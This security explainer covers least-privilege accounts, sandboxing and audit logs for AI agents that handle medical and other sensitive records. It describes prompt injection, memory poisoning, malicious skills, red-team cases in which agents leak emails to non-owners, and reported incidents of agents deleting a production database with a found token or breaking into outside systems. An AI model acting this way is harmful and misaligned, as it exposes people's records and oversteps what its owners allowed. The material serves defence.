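# Least-privilege isolation and audit logging for AI agents that handle sensitive data

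## What can an AI agent do on a computer, and what does least privilege change?

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary programs that open files, run commands, query databases or send messages. Agents use these tools to write software and fill in spreadsheets, and can also use them to work on medical charts, bank files and personnel folders. Least-privilege isolation means giving an agent access only to what its task needs and having the operating system enforce that limit. Audit logging means recording who did what to which data and when. Both practices were developed on shared computers decades before language models existed, and much of the technique still applies because an agent runs on a computer like any other program.

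### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, builds its input, carries out its tool calls and stores its state. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) sets out this cycle as an algorithm. The runtime waits for an event, such as a message from the user or a scheduled trigger. It fetches the session's history and any relevant notes from earlier sessions, adds descriptions of the available tools, and assembles a system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the model's input. It then adds the user's request and sends this list of messages to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. The cycle stops when the model signals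 that the task is complete or when the runtime reaches its step limit.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the shell tool in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The tool accepts a command, a working directory and a time limit. When the model calls it with `cat README.md`, a command that prints a file, Codex runs the command as a new process on the user's machine and adds the output to the prompt. One user request can lead to hundreds of these tool calls. Every call to the model includes the earlier conversation, so the text of a file that the agent read at the start of a task is still in the input at the end, unless the runtime has condensed the history.

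An agent's model and runtime can run on different machines. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) splits the agent into a local host process and a remote model that keeps nothing between calls. The host holds the conversation and starts the tools, and since it is an ordinary process, an administrator can stop it or cap its memory with standard commands. When an agent is split this way, controls on a hospital's computer can restrict the runtime and the tools, but not the model in a provider's data centre, which receives whatever the runtime sends it.

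The agent also keeps information between sessions. Pirch and colleagues count its notes, settings, credentials, permissions and skills as persistent state. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task. Session histories and tool outputs are supposed to be temporary, but they can hold sensitive text that never appeared in the answer to the user, and an update to the agent's memory can make that text permanent.

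### Whose rights does a tool call have?

An operating system ties every process to an account. Linux identifies the account by a number, the user ID, which a new process normally inherits from the process that started it. File permissions refer to these accounts. The administrator account, called root on Linux, automatically passes most permission checks, so a program running as root can usually read anything on the machine.

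A process cannot access the disk directly. It has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a system call, which is a request to do something such as open a file, start a program or make a network connection. Pirch and colleagues point out that on Unix-like systems, almost every attempt to read stored data passes through a single system call, `read`. The process must make another call to open the file before it can first read it, and the kernel then checks whether the file's permissions allow access by the account the process runs under.

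When an agent is asked to print a patient's note, the model outputs a line of text that names a command. The runtime parses the line and makes a system call to start the command as a new process under the runtime's account. That process makes another system call to open the note, and the kernel either grants the request or returns an error. The kernel's check is the same whether a person or a model chose the command. If a clinician started the agent in the usual way, the process runs under the clinician's user ID and has all of the clinician's rights.

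Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, describe this condition as running "in effect at ring 0", after the processor mode in which a kernel runs. They mean that nothing inside the agent runs at a lower privilege level. A user's request, a web page and a downloaded skill can all shape the model's output, and the output runs with the same authority whichever of them produced it. Taken literally, the phrase overstates the agent's access, since an agent under an ordinary account still cannot open files that the kernel denies to that account.

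Agent projects borrow operating-system terms, which can be confusing. *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls its own software layer a kernel and the requests to it, such as `llm_generate` and `tool_run`, system calls. This layer schedules work and checks which agents may see one another's data, but it sits above the operating system's kernel and relies on it to reach the hardware. Confining an agent's processes depends on the operating system's kernel.

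Any such scheme also has a trusted computing base, the components that must all work correctly for the protection to hold. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that controls what agents may do, includes in this base the runtime's managers, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system and the human operator at the moment of approving a request. It excludes the model's output, retrieved documents, tool results and the text of generated skills, all of which an attacker may control. A limit that the kernel places on the agent's whole account requires less trust, because a bug in the runtime can do a great deal of damage inside that account but does not by itself open another account's files. The kernel must still work correctly, and whoever set the permissions must have set them correctly.

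### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the kernel

Suppose the system prompt contains the instruction "Read only the files of the patient named in the request." The model will probably comply most of the time. But the instruction reaches the model through the same channel as the contents of every file the agent opens, and it does not stop the runtime from opening another patient's file if the model requests one. Pirch and colleagues therefore class such security guidance as suggestion, which later text in the model's input can override.

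Li and colleagues measure rules in a prompt against the criteria that the security specialist James Anderson set for a reference monitor, the component that checks access. This component must be impossible to bypass, resistant to tampering and open to verification. Rules in a prompt meet none of these criteria, because a process can act without consulting the rules, later text can change their effect, and nobody can verify by inspecting a model that it will always follow them.

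Writing the rule as program code helps, but how much it helps depends largely on where the code is placed. Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found access checks attached to individual tools. A file write that the file tool blocked succeeded when the agent used the shell instead, because the check covered only the file tool. When the kernel enforces the same limit on the process and its children, the limit applies to both the file tool and the shell.

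According to Bolin, Codex inserts a message into the prompt that describes its sandbox (the restricted environment in which its shell commands run), including file permissions and network access. The message informs the model of these limits, and the sandbox enforces them. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from outside servers have to supply their own protection.

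Instructions are still useful. A kernel can control whether a process opens a file of laboratory results, but it can't determine whether a particular result belongs in a letter to the patient's employer. The model and the people who check its work have to make such judgements about meaning.

### The model as an untrusted user

Operating systems have long had to handle users who make mistakes, fall for fraud or act in bad faith, without first working out which is which. Pirch and colleagues propose the same approach for agents, treating the model as an untrusted user and its tools as system calls. Protection should hold even when a model follows an instruction hidden in a document, just as it should when a person falls for a phishing email. They consider it infeasible for the foreseeable future to make models resistant to such manipulation, and their tests of four agent systems assume this.

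Accepting the design doesn't require thinking of the model as an enemy, since the same file permission stops a deceived model and a careless one. *Agentao* (2026), another runtime design, treats the model as an unreliable decision-maker that may misunderstand a policy or choose an unsafe action, and it does not consider natural-language instructions a dependable security boundary. *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, states that the company's models are designed to resist hidden instructions but still recommends layers of outside controls.

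Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), which documents a preview feature of Windows, also describes agents as vulnerable to the same attacks as other users and software. One of its principles is that an agent must never have more rights than the user who started it. That is a sensible maximum, but it is far too broad as a working limit when the user is a physician with access to a whole ward.

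The comparison with a user fails inside a single agent. The kernel can keep two hospital employees apart by their accounts, but it cannot separate the system prompt, the patient's notes and any hostile text in those notes, because they all go into one model input. Li and colleagues' main complaint about existing defences is that they confine the agent as a whole and leave its interior unprotected. They are right about this gap, but confining the whole agent still determines which records can reach it, and for a hospital that is a large part of the problem.

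### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in 1975, writing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

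Least privilege reduces an agent's reach, meaning the records, credentials and systems that its process could touch if an attacker took it over completely. It does not make a wrong action less likely. Reach is a useful measure because an administrator can work it out from accounts and permissions without predicting what the model will do.

A second principle from the same paper, complete mediation, requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The requirement extends to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and it calls for caution about reusing earlier decisions, because the authority may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together, warns that if a system evaluates an agent's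 permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. Ordinary Linux file permissions also fall slightly short of complete mediation, because the kernel checks them when a process opens a file, and a process that already has the file open can continue reading it after an administrator withdraws permission.

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that systems should deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate access, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions silently allows access that should have been blocked. People are less likely to notice a mistaken refusal when an agent is doing the work. A conventional program that cannot open a file usually stops with an error, but an agent may carry on and produce a fluent document without the missing information. The system therefore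 needs to report refusals to a person as well as to the model.

### One patient's discharge summary

Suppose a hospital physician asks an agent to draft a discharge summary, which tells a patient's next clinician what happened in hospital and what treatment should follow. The summary draws on one patient's admission note, daily notes, test results and medication list, which the hospital's software has already put in a separate folder. The physician starts the agent on a ward workstation, under the account that also holds the rest of the day's work.

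| Resource | Within reach under the clinician's account | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Patient files | Every patient file the clinician can open | Read access to one patient's folder |
| Other documents | Email, downloads, staff rosters, shared drives | Read access to a summary template |
| Changes to files | Anything the clinician can edit or delete | One new draft |
| Credentials | Saved passwords and open sessions in the record system | None held by the agent |
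| Network | Any service the workstation can contact | The model service |
| Programs | Any command the clinician can run | A few programs that read and convert text |
| The agent's log | Possibly the power to alter it | No power to alter it |

The difference between the two columns is access the agent doesn't need for the summary. To remove much of it, Anthropic's guide suggests exposing only the necessary directories (preferably read-only), restricting the network to specific destinations, and keeping credentials in a separate process that adds them to the agent's requests. These limits don't affect the physician, who can still open every chart on the ward and who reads, corrects and files the draft in person.

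Deciding what the task needs is harder than it looks in the table. If the patient's allergy is recorded only in the notes of an earlier admission, and those notes are in another folder, an agent with the narrow grant will leave the allergy out of its summary, which is dangerous. Someone who understands the clinical work has to decide what the agent can access, and the agent needs a way to request one more file without getting access to the whole archive.

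### Why disclosure is different from a crash

A record is sensitive when its release could harm the person or organisation it concerns. Health records are the obvious case, and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers identifiable health data as "protected health information". Other examples are bank statements, credit histories, court files, letters between lawyers and clients, and personnel files with pay, appraisals and disciplinary matters. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples from 1975 included credit bureaus, police systems, online medical records, and a report that shows how well the warehouse manager is doing the job.

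They divided security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use, which includes crashing the system. A crash can be serious on a busy ward, but staff can restart the program and restore the files from a backup. A backup can also repair an altered record, if somebody notices the change before a clinician acts on the wrong dose. But once a copy of a record has left the hospital, deleting the original or closing the agent's account does not bring it back. A bank can make a leaked card number useless by issuing a new one, but a hospital cannot do the same for a diagnosis.

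For that reason, the six agencies' advice is stricter than least privilege alone. They tell organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Discharge summaries are sensitive, so a hospital that lets an agent handle them is accepting a risk the agencies advise against, however narrow the agent's folder access.

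Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the idea that a reliable record of a compromise might sometimes take the place of prevention. In their example, the owners of a tactical plan can draw up another if they learn that the enemy has seen it. A medical history can't be replaced that way, so a hospital can use an audit log to find out whose records leaked and whom to warn, but it needs access limits to prevent the leak.

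## What can go wrong when an agent can reach sensitive records?

An outsider can expose or delete records through an agent by hiding instructions in a document, publishing a harmful skill, persuading the agent to help, or stealing its passwords. Records can also leak or disappear without an attacker if the agent passes one user's information to another, makes a mistake, or pursues a goal nobody gave it. The damage depends on what the agent could reach, so it helps to ask what access each failure needed.

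### The confused deputy

Several of these attacks share a structure that programmers recognised long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a program that can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

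The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its rights on their behalf. Nobody had to break into it or change its code. An agent that works under a clinician's account is in the same position when it reads a letter from outside the hospital. If the letter's author tricks the agent into opening charts that the author can't open, the kernel allows the request.

Colyer's 2016 summary of *Capability Myths Demolished*, a paper by Miller and colleagues, links the problem to ambient authority, in which a program's rights apply automatically to every request it makes. The remedy is to make the program specify which right it is using for each request. At Tymshare, the customer could have given the compiler an open file instead of a file name, and the compiler would then have written the debugging output using only the customer's right. This works for a compiler because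 its programmer can keep the two sets of rights separate. But a model receives its owner's request and a stranger's text in one input, and if it can follow the wrong instruction, it can also choose the wrong right. It is therefore safer not to give the agent rights it does not need.

### Hidden instructions and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection turns an agent into a confused deputy through the text it reads. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, retrieved documents, emails and tool outputs among the places where an attacker can hide instructions. OpenClaw is a popular open-source runtime that connects a model to a user's files, programs and messaging apps. For the agent that drafts discharge summaries, the instructions could be hidden in a referral letter from another clinic. If the model treats them as a request, the resulting tool call runs with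 the clinician's rights. The clinician may not notice, because the agent can still finish the summary.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content, and if the agent follows them, it can send the private data out. It can do this through an email, a request to a website, an image that loads from one, or a link for the user to click.

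One tool can supply all three capabilities. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issue reports, which an attacker can write, and could open private code repositories and submit changes that exposed their contents. Willison reports that vendors fixed most such vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But no vendor can do that for a user who combines tools from several sources.

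Removing any one of the three blocks this route to theft. An agent can't draft a discharge summary without the chart, and charts contain letters from outside the hospital, so the agent's outside connection is usually the easiest part for a hospital to restrict. Developers can also divide a task into stages with different permissions. Willison is sceptical of products that try to recognise hostile text, because a filter that catches 95% of attacks still fails by the standards of web security. An attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction until one version gets through.

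The trifecta rule covers theft but not damage. Hostile text can still lead an agent with no outside connection to delete a note or write a false dose into one.

An injected instruction can also outlast the document that carried it. Wang and colleagues describe memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a false rule or fact into an agent's stored notes and the agent retrieves it in later tasks. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) summarises an experiment with multi-step attacks that left lasting instructions in the agent's workspace. These attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that strongly resisted a single hostile message. An administrator who deletes the original letter therefore also has to check the agent's memory.

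### Skills from strangers

An attacker can use a skill's code, which runs with the agent's rights, or its instructions, which enter the model's input looking like legitimate guidance. Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, so a skill can have one without being malicious.

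Nobody has a dependable count of malicious skills. Zheng and colleagues used three scanners to analyse 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged as malicious, over 80% were flagged by only one and 0.69% by all three. The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mainly searches for known kinds of malware, while SkillSpector assesses the risk in a skill's instructions to the agent. A skill that passes one scanner may fail another, so an organisation that relies on a single scan can't tell whether to trust the result.

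Even a skill written in good faith can depend on software that an attacker has altered. In early 2026 an attacker took over the publishing credentials for Axios, a package that other programs install, and released a version that fetched remote-control software during installation. Zheng and colleagues say this affected OpenClaw deployments. The attacker didn't have to deceive a model, because installing the package was enough to run the harmful code.

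### Instructions from someone who is not the owner

An outsider can also ask an agent for sensitive records. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six agents, a practice known as red teaming. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the researchers' personal files. The agents could use email and the group-chat service Discord, rewrite their own instructions and memory, and run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too.

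A researcher who did not own the agent called Ash asked it for a list of recent emails and presented the request as urgent. Ash returned 124 records with senders' addresses, subject lines and message numbers. Most of the emails had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text of the messages, Ash supplied the contents of nine unrelated emails. Running Ash in a virtual machine didn't prevent this, because the mailbox was inside the machine and Ash was allowed to reply to the researcher.

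In another test, the team planted a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank details and medical information in ordinary emails. The agent Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number but then disclosed it, unredacted, when a non-owner asked for the email that contained it. The refusal depended on how the request was worded. A file permission denying Jarvis access to the mailbox would have blocked both requests.

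The eleven case studies also cover deletion, wasted resources and impersonation, and one of them describes useful cooperation between agents.

| Case study | What happened | Access it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disproportionate response | Ash wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret | Power to change the mail software |
| 2. Non-owner instructions | Ash disclosed 124 email records and nine message texts | The whole mailbox and a reply channel |
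| 3. Sensitive information | Jarvis disclosed identity and bank details | The owner's unredacted emails |
| 4. Looping | Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days | Unlimited messages and background processes |
| 5. Denial of service | About ten large attachments overwhelmed an email server | Storage without a quota for each sender |
| 6. Provider values | The model service cut off answers on political topics | Dependence on an outside model provider |
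| 7. Agent harm | Ash deleted stored names and agreed to leave the chat server under pressure | Power to edit its own memory |
| 8. Identity spoofing | Ash deleted its configuration and memory files for an impostor | Power to edit those files, and trust in a display name |
| 9. Collaboration | One agent taught another to download papers | Messages between agents, shell and network access |
| 10. Agent corruption | Ash followed rules that an outsider kept editing, and removed people from the chat server | A stored link to an outside document, and moderator rights |
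| 11. Libel | Ash emailed a false accusation to its contacts | The contact list and permission to send to all of it |

In the identity case, someone changed their Discord display name to impersonate the owner of an agent called Ash. In an existing channel, Ash detected the impostor because the person's user ID had not changed. When the same person opened a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's fixed user ID in the agent's instructions, which would help within Discord. Having the runtime check identity would be stronger, because the model would then never have to judge whether the person was the owner.

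Some attacks failed. An agent rejected more than fourteen variations of a message with false claims of authority, and another refused to forge an email sender's address. Jarvis also refused to alter stored emails directly, even though the mail server's data was on shared storage. The emails' protection therefore depended on the model's refusal. If the mail data had belonged to a separate account and Jarvis had lacked administrator rights, the kernel would also have blocked the change.

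The study shows that these failures can happen with capable models and broad permissions. It can't show how often they happen, because the researchers were looking for individual failures and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They also did not repeat the attacks with narrower permissions, so the access column lists what each failure needed, but the study can't show how well restricting that access would have worked.

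### Leakage between users of one agent

An agent that serves several people can leak information without anyone telling it to. It may keep what one person confides in its history or notes, and can draw on it later when answering someone else. In the first case study, the agent Ash said it would reply "silently via email only" but posted the reply on a public Discord channel, which revealed that the secret existed. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents did not reliably track who could read which channel.

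Deleting information from one place may leave it in another. After the agent Ash removed a researcher's name from its memory files, the name was still in the conversation that the runtime sent to the model. In the same way, a shared agent on a hospital ward could carry one physician's confidential question into a colleague's session. Checking who can use the agent won't prevent this, because both physicians may have legitimate hospital accounts.

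### Exposed credentials and honest mistakes

A password or access token can extend an agent's reach well beyond the files on its computer, and it can also let an outsider bypass the agent. Zheng and colleagues cite a March 2026 investigation by the security journalist Brian Krebs, which found hundreds of OpenClaw administration pages open to the public internet. These pages leaked configuration files containing the keys and tokens that the agents used for other services. A separate flaw in earlier versions of OpenClaw let an attacker obtain a user's token after one click on a malicious link and then take control of the agent.

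In April 2026, PocketOS lost its database through a combination of an exposed credential and a mistake. The company makes software that rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer management, and it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). The AI Incident Database's page *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April.

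The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing. According to Crane, it searched for an access token and found one in another file. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, which deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The safety rules in the agent's instructions did not prevent this, and the agent later listed the ones it had broken.

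TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports three conditions that made the error so damaging: the token gave access to more than the test environment, Railway required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. A token that worked only in the test environment would have confined the same mistake to test data. Permissions on the agent's computer could have hidden the token, but once the agent had it, they could not limit what the agent did on Railway's servers.

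Railway eventually recovered the data. It now holds deleted data for 48 hours before permanently removing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. Such a delay is a good defence against mistaken deletion, but it would not protect customer records that had already leaked.

### An aim that nobody gave the agent

A model may also do something that neither its owner nor an attacker asked for. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had assigned them ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity problems. An internal research prototype and the model GPT-5.6 Sol led the effort. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had a lot of time and computing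 budget.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing a health research task accessed public and non-public data on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI informed the government on 10 September. The company said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names but had not accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

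In both cases, the agents crossed a boundary while doing work that people had assigned. This is evidence that they used unauthorised means to complete a task, which is weaker than evidence that they had lasting goals of their own, but the records are at risk either way. An agent that keeps looking for a way past each refusal is also harder to contain in a sandbox than one that makes a single careless mistake.

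### Which measures meet which threats?

Five measures address these threats: a separate account for the agent, kernel isolation in a sandbox, files limited to the records needed for the task, an audit log, and an egress filter, which limits the outside destinations a process can contact.

In the table, "prevents" means a measure blocks the stated route if an administrator has configured it correctly. "Limits" means it reduces the possible damage, and "reveals" means it only helps people find out afterwards. The ratings assume that the agent cannot alter the log. Many entries read "limits" because of the confused deputy problem. The operating system can block the agent's access to a record, but it cannot detect whose purpose a permitted access serves.

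| Threat | Separate account | Kernel isolation | Narrowed files | Egress filter | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Limits loss to files the account can open | Limits what hijacked commands can touch | Limits loss to the task's records | Prevents direct contact with unlisted destinations | Reveals |
| Malicious skill | Limits its code to the agent's rights | Limits its code to the sandbox | Limits loss to the task's records | Prevents direct contact with unlisted destinations | Reveals |
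| Instructions from a non-owner | Limits what the agent can disclose or change | Limits which commands can do harm | Limits loss to the task's records | Little effect on replies through a permitted channel | Reveals, including the requester if logged |
| Exposed credentials | Prevents reading keys reserved for other accounts | Prevents reading keys outside the sandbox | Prevents finding keys in unrelated files | Limits where the agent can use a key | Reveals the agent's use, but not a thief's use elsewhere |
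| Leakage between users | Prevents leaks through files if each user's agent has its own account | Prevents leaks through shared storage if each user has a separate sandbox | Limits what can pass between users | Little effect | Reveals |
| Honest mistake | Limits damage to what the account can change | Limits damage to the sandbox | Prevents changes to read-only originals | Limits commands to outside services | Reveals, and can guide repair |
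| Aim that nobody gave | Limits the files available | Limits the programs and devices available | Limits the records available | Limits the outside systems available | Reveals |

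## How do separate operating-system accounts tie an agent to a role?

A hospital can give an agent its own account, as it would a new employee, and let that account open only the files the job requires. The kernel then checks the agent's processes against this account's permissions instead of the clinician's. The protection this gives depends largely on who owns the files and how many patients one account covers.

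### User IDs, groups and permission bits

Every Linux process has a user ID and one or more group IDs. A group is a named list of accounts, such as those of a ward's staff. Every file has one owner, one group and nine permission bits, which allow or refuse reading, writing and executing for the owner, members of the group and everyone else. Administrators usually write the bits as three digits, one for each of these three classes, adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. Mode 640 lets the owner read and write (4 + 2), lets the group read (4) and gives everyone else no access.

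The bits work differently on a folder. Read permission lets a process list the names in it, and execute permission lets the process reach the files inside. To open a file, a process needs execute permission on every folder along the path. With both write and execute permission on a folder, a process can add, rename and delete files in it. Mode 750 therefore gives the owner full control of a folder and lets the group list its contents and reach the files inside.

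The kernel applies only one of the three digits. If the process's user ID matches the owner, the kernel uses the first digit, even when the group's digit would allow more. Otherwise it uses the second digit if one of the process's groups matches, and the third if none does.

In the discharge-summary example, suppose the hospital's record software runs under an account called `export` and copies one patient's documents into a folder. The agent runs under the account `agent`. A group called `summary` has two members, the agent and the physician.

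| Item | Owner | Group | Mode | Agent | Physician | Other ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder of source documents | `export` | `summary` | 750 | List and enter | List and enter | No access |
| Notes, results and medication list | `export` | `summary` | 640 | Read | Read | No access |
| Draft folder | `agent` | `summary` | 750 | List, enter, add and delete files | List and enter | No access |
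| Draft summary | `agent` | `summary` | 640 | Read and change | Read | No access |
| Another patient's folder | `export` | `summary2` | 750 | No access | List and enter, if in `summary2` | No access |

The agent can read the notes but not alter them, and the physician can copy the draft into the record system to correct and file it. Drafts need a separate folder because deleting a file requires write permission on its folder, not on the file itself. If the agent could write to the folder of source documents, it could delete a read-only laboratory result and replace it with a new file of the same name.

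### Why ownership is more power than writing

A file's owner can change its permission bits. If the agent owned the patient's notes and the hospital had set them to 440, which is read-only, the agent could run `chmod 640` and then edit them. It could also run `chmod 644`, which lets any account that can reach the file read it. A process with write access only through a group can change a file's contents but not its permission bits. The source documents should therefore belong to `export`, even if a later task requires the agent to edit one of them.

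The agent owns its draft and the draft folder, so it could open both to other accounts. The hospital can prevent this by placing the two folders inside an outer one that belongs to root and that only the `summary` group can enter. But the agent could still copy a note into a public folder such as `/tmp` and make the copy readable to everyone. Discretionary access control has this limit in general, so some systems add mandatory access control, whose rules an owner cannot override.

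### One account for how many patients?

Suppose the hospital has 600 inpatients and each clinician looks after 15 of them. An agent using an account for the whole ward physician role can open all 600 patients' records, because the account has to cover any patient a physician might treat. The agent can open only 15 records if the account is limited to one clinician's patients, and only one if the account is for a single discharge summary.

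| One account for each | Records within reach | Accounts the hospital needs | What the account identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 600 | One for each role | The kind of work |
| Agent | 600, if it serves every ward | One for each agent | The agent, but not the person it served |
| Human user | 15 | 40, if no two clinicians share a patient | The person whose agent it was, but not the task |
| Task | 1 | About 120 new ones a day | The task, and the person if the hospital keeps a list |

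The last row assumes an average stay of five days, so about 120 patients leave each day. The hospital would have to create and retire about 43,800 accounts a year. If the clean-up failed once in a hundred times, about 440 leftover accounts would accumulate a year, each with access to a record that nobody is working on.

Linux stores a file's owner as a number, so a new account that receives a retired account's number also owns any files the old account left behind. Systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, can reduce the work of cleaning up old accounts by assigning a temporary user ID when a service starts and releasing it when the service stops. For its preview of agent accounts on Windows, Microsoft lists as a known issue that the accounts' profiles remain on some company-managed computers after the agent's session ends.

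Giving each clinician one account saves less work than it seems to, because permissions still have to change whenever a clinician's patient list does. With 120 patients leaving and about 120 arriving each day, somebody has to make about 240 permission changes. Once the hospital has a program that makes these changes reliably, having it create temporary accounts as well adds little work. Without such a program, an account for each clinician is more realistic, because staff who change permissions by hand 240 times a day will be tempted to grant access to the whole ward at once.

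A role can be a group instead of an account. At least one hospital design gives each role its own account. But a hospital could give each summary-writing agent its own account, put those accounts in a group that can read the templates, and grant each account access to its own patients' records separately. The agents would then share the role's tools but not its 600 records.

### OpenAI's Codex on Windows

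A separate account can enforce limits on an agent that restrictions on the user's own account cannot, as Codex shows. Codex normally reads files almost anywhere on the computer, writes only in the folder where it is working, and has no internet access unless the user allows it. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by the OpenAI engineer Wiesen, describes two attempts to enforce these limits. Before these attempts, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions.

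The first design ran commands under the user's own account. Windows identifies accounts and groups by security identifiers, and each file has an access control list stating what each identifier may do. OpenAI created an identifier, `sandbox-write`, that belonged to no person and had permission to write in the working folder. It then started each command with a write-restricted token, a record of the process's identity that also holds a list of identifiers. Windows allows a write under this token only if both the user and at least one identifier on the list have permission. The list contained `sandbox-write`, the current login session and the built-in group Everyone.

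A command could therefore change the project but not most of the user's other documents. It could still write to any folder that Everyone may write to, because the second check succeeds there too. OpenAI's *Windows* documentation explains that Codex warns users about such folders because it cannot fully protect them. Inside the project, OpenAI also denied `sandbox-write` access to a few folders, including the one that holds the project's version history.

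The first design was much weaker on network access. OpenAI wanted it to work without an administrator's approval, which ruled out firewall rules. Codex changed settings that many programs check before connecting, so that their web traffic went to a dead address. It also put dummy versions of remote-login tools where they would be found before the real ones. Any program that ignored these settings and opened its own connection could still reach the internet.

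Windows Firewall could not block only the agent's commands while they ran as the user. Its rules cannot match an extra identifier in a token, such as `sandbox-write`. A rule for `codex.exe` would miss the copies of Git or Python that Codex starts, and a rule for `python.exe` would also block the user's own Python programs. A rule for the user's account would block the user's own network access too. OpenAI therefore had to run the agent's commands under a different account.

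The current design creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, which requires an administrator's approval during setup. The firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline` and do not apply to `CodexSandboxOnline`. Setup encrypts both accounts' passwords and stores them where neither account can read them. Codex still runs as the user, and Windows would not let it reliably start a restricted command under another account, so it starts a small helper program as one of the sandbox accounts. The helper creates the write-restricted token and runs the command with it.

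Read access remains broad because OpenAI wanted it to match the user's. By default, one Windows user cannot read another's profile folder, where personal documents are usually stored, so the new accounts could not open many of the files Codex needed. Setup gives them read permission for the user's profile and for the main system and program folders. Wiesen presents this as a compatibility measure, and it may be reasonable on a programmer's laptop. On a ward workstation, it would let the agent read every chart the physician had saved under Documents. The offline account would stop a command from sending a chart out directly, but Codex would still pass the command's output to the model.

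Separate accounts can be used to limit which files an agent's commands can read. *Commit graph* (2026), a copy of Codex's change history, includes a March 2026 change that made this possible in the two-account sandbox. The single-account version kept full read access. OpenAI keeps that version as a fallback for computers where setup fails, for instance because company policy forbids new local accounts or firewall changes. Even if setup creates the accounts, policy may deny them the right to start programs. A hospital with tightly managed workstations is likely to have such policies, so its IT staff need to approve the accounts in advance, or the agent may run in the weaker sandbox.

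### Microsoft's accounts for agents

Windows can run agents in several ways, only some of which use a separate account. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced a preview in which an agent runs under its own standard account, which has no administrator rights. An administrator must turn the feature on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. An agent can request read and write access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. Later preview versions ask the user for consent and keep a separate setting for each agent, but each setting covers all six folders together.

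This account can read less of the computer than Codex can, but it can write to more of the user's documents. To share only one patient's folder, a physician would need to store it elsewhere and give the agent access to that folder specifically. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says that agents can access only resources the user explicitly grants, but Microsoft's documentation of the preview makes an exception for folders that all signed-in users can open. The agent could therefore open a chart in a shared public folder without requesting access.

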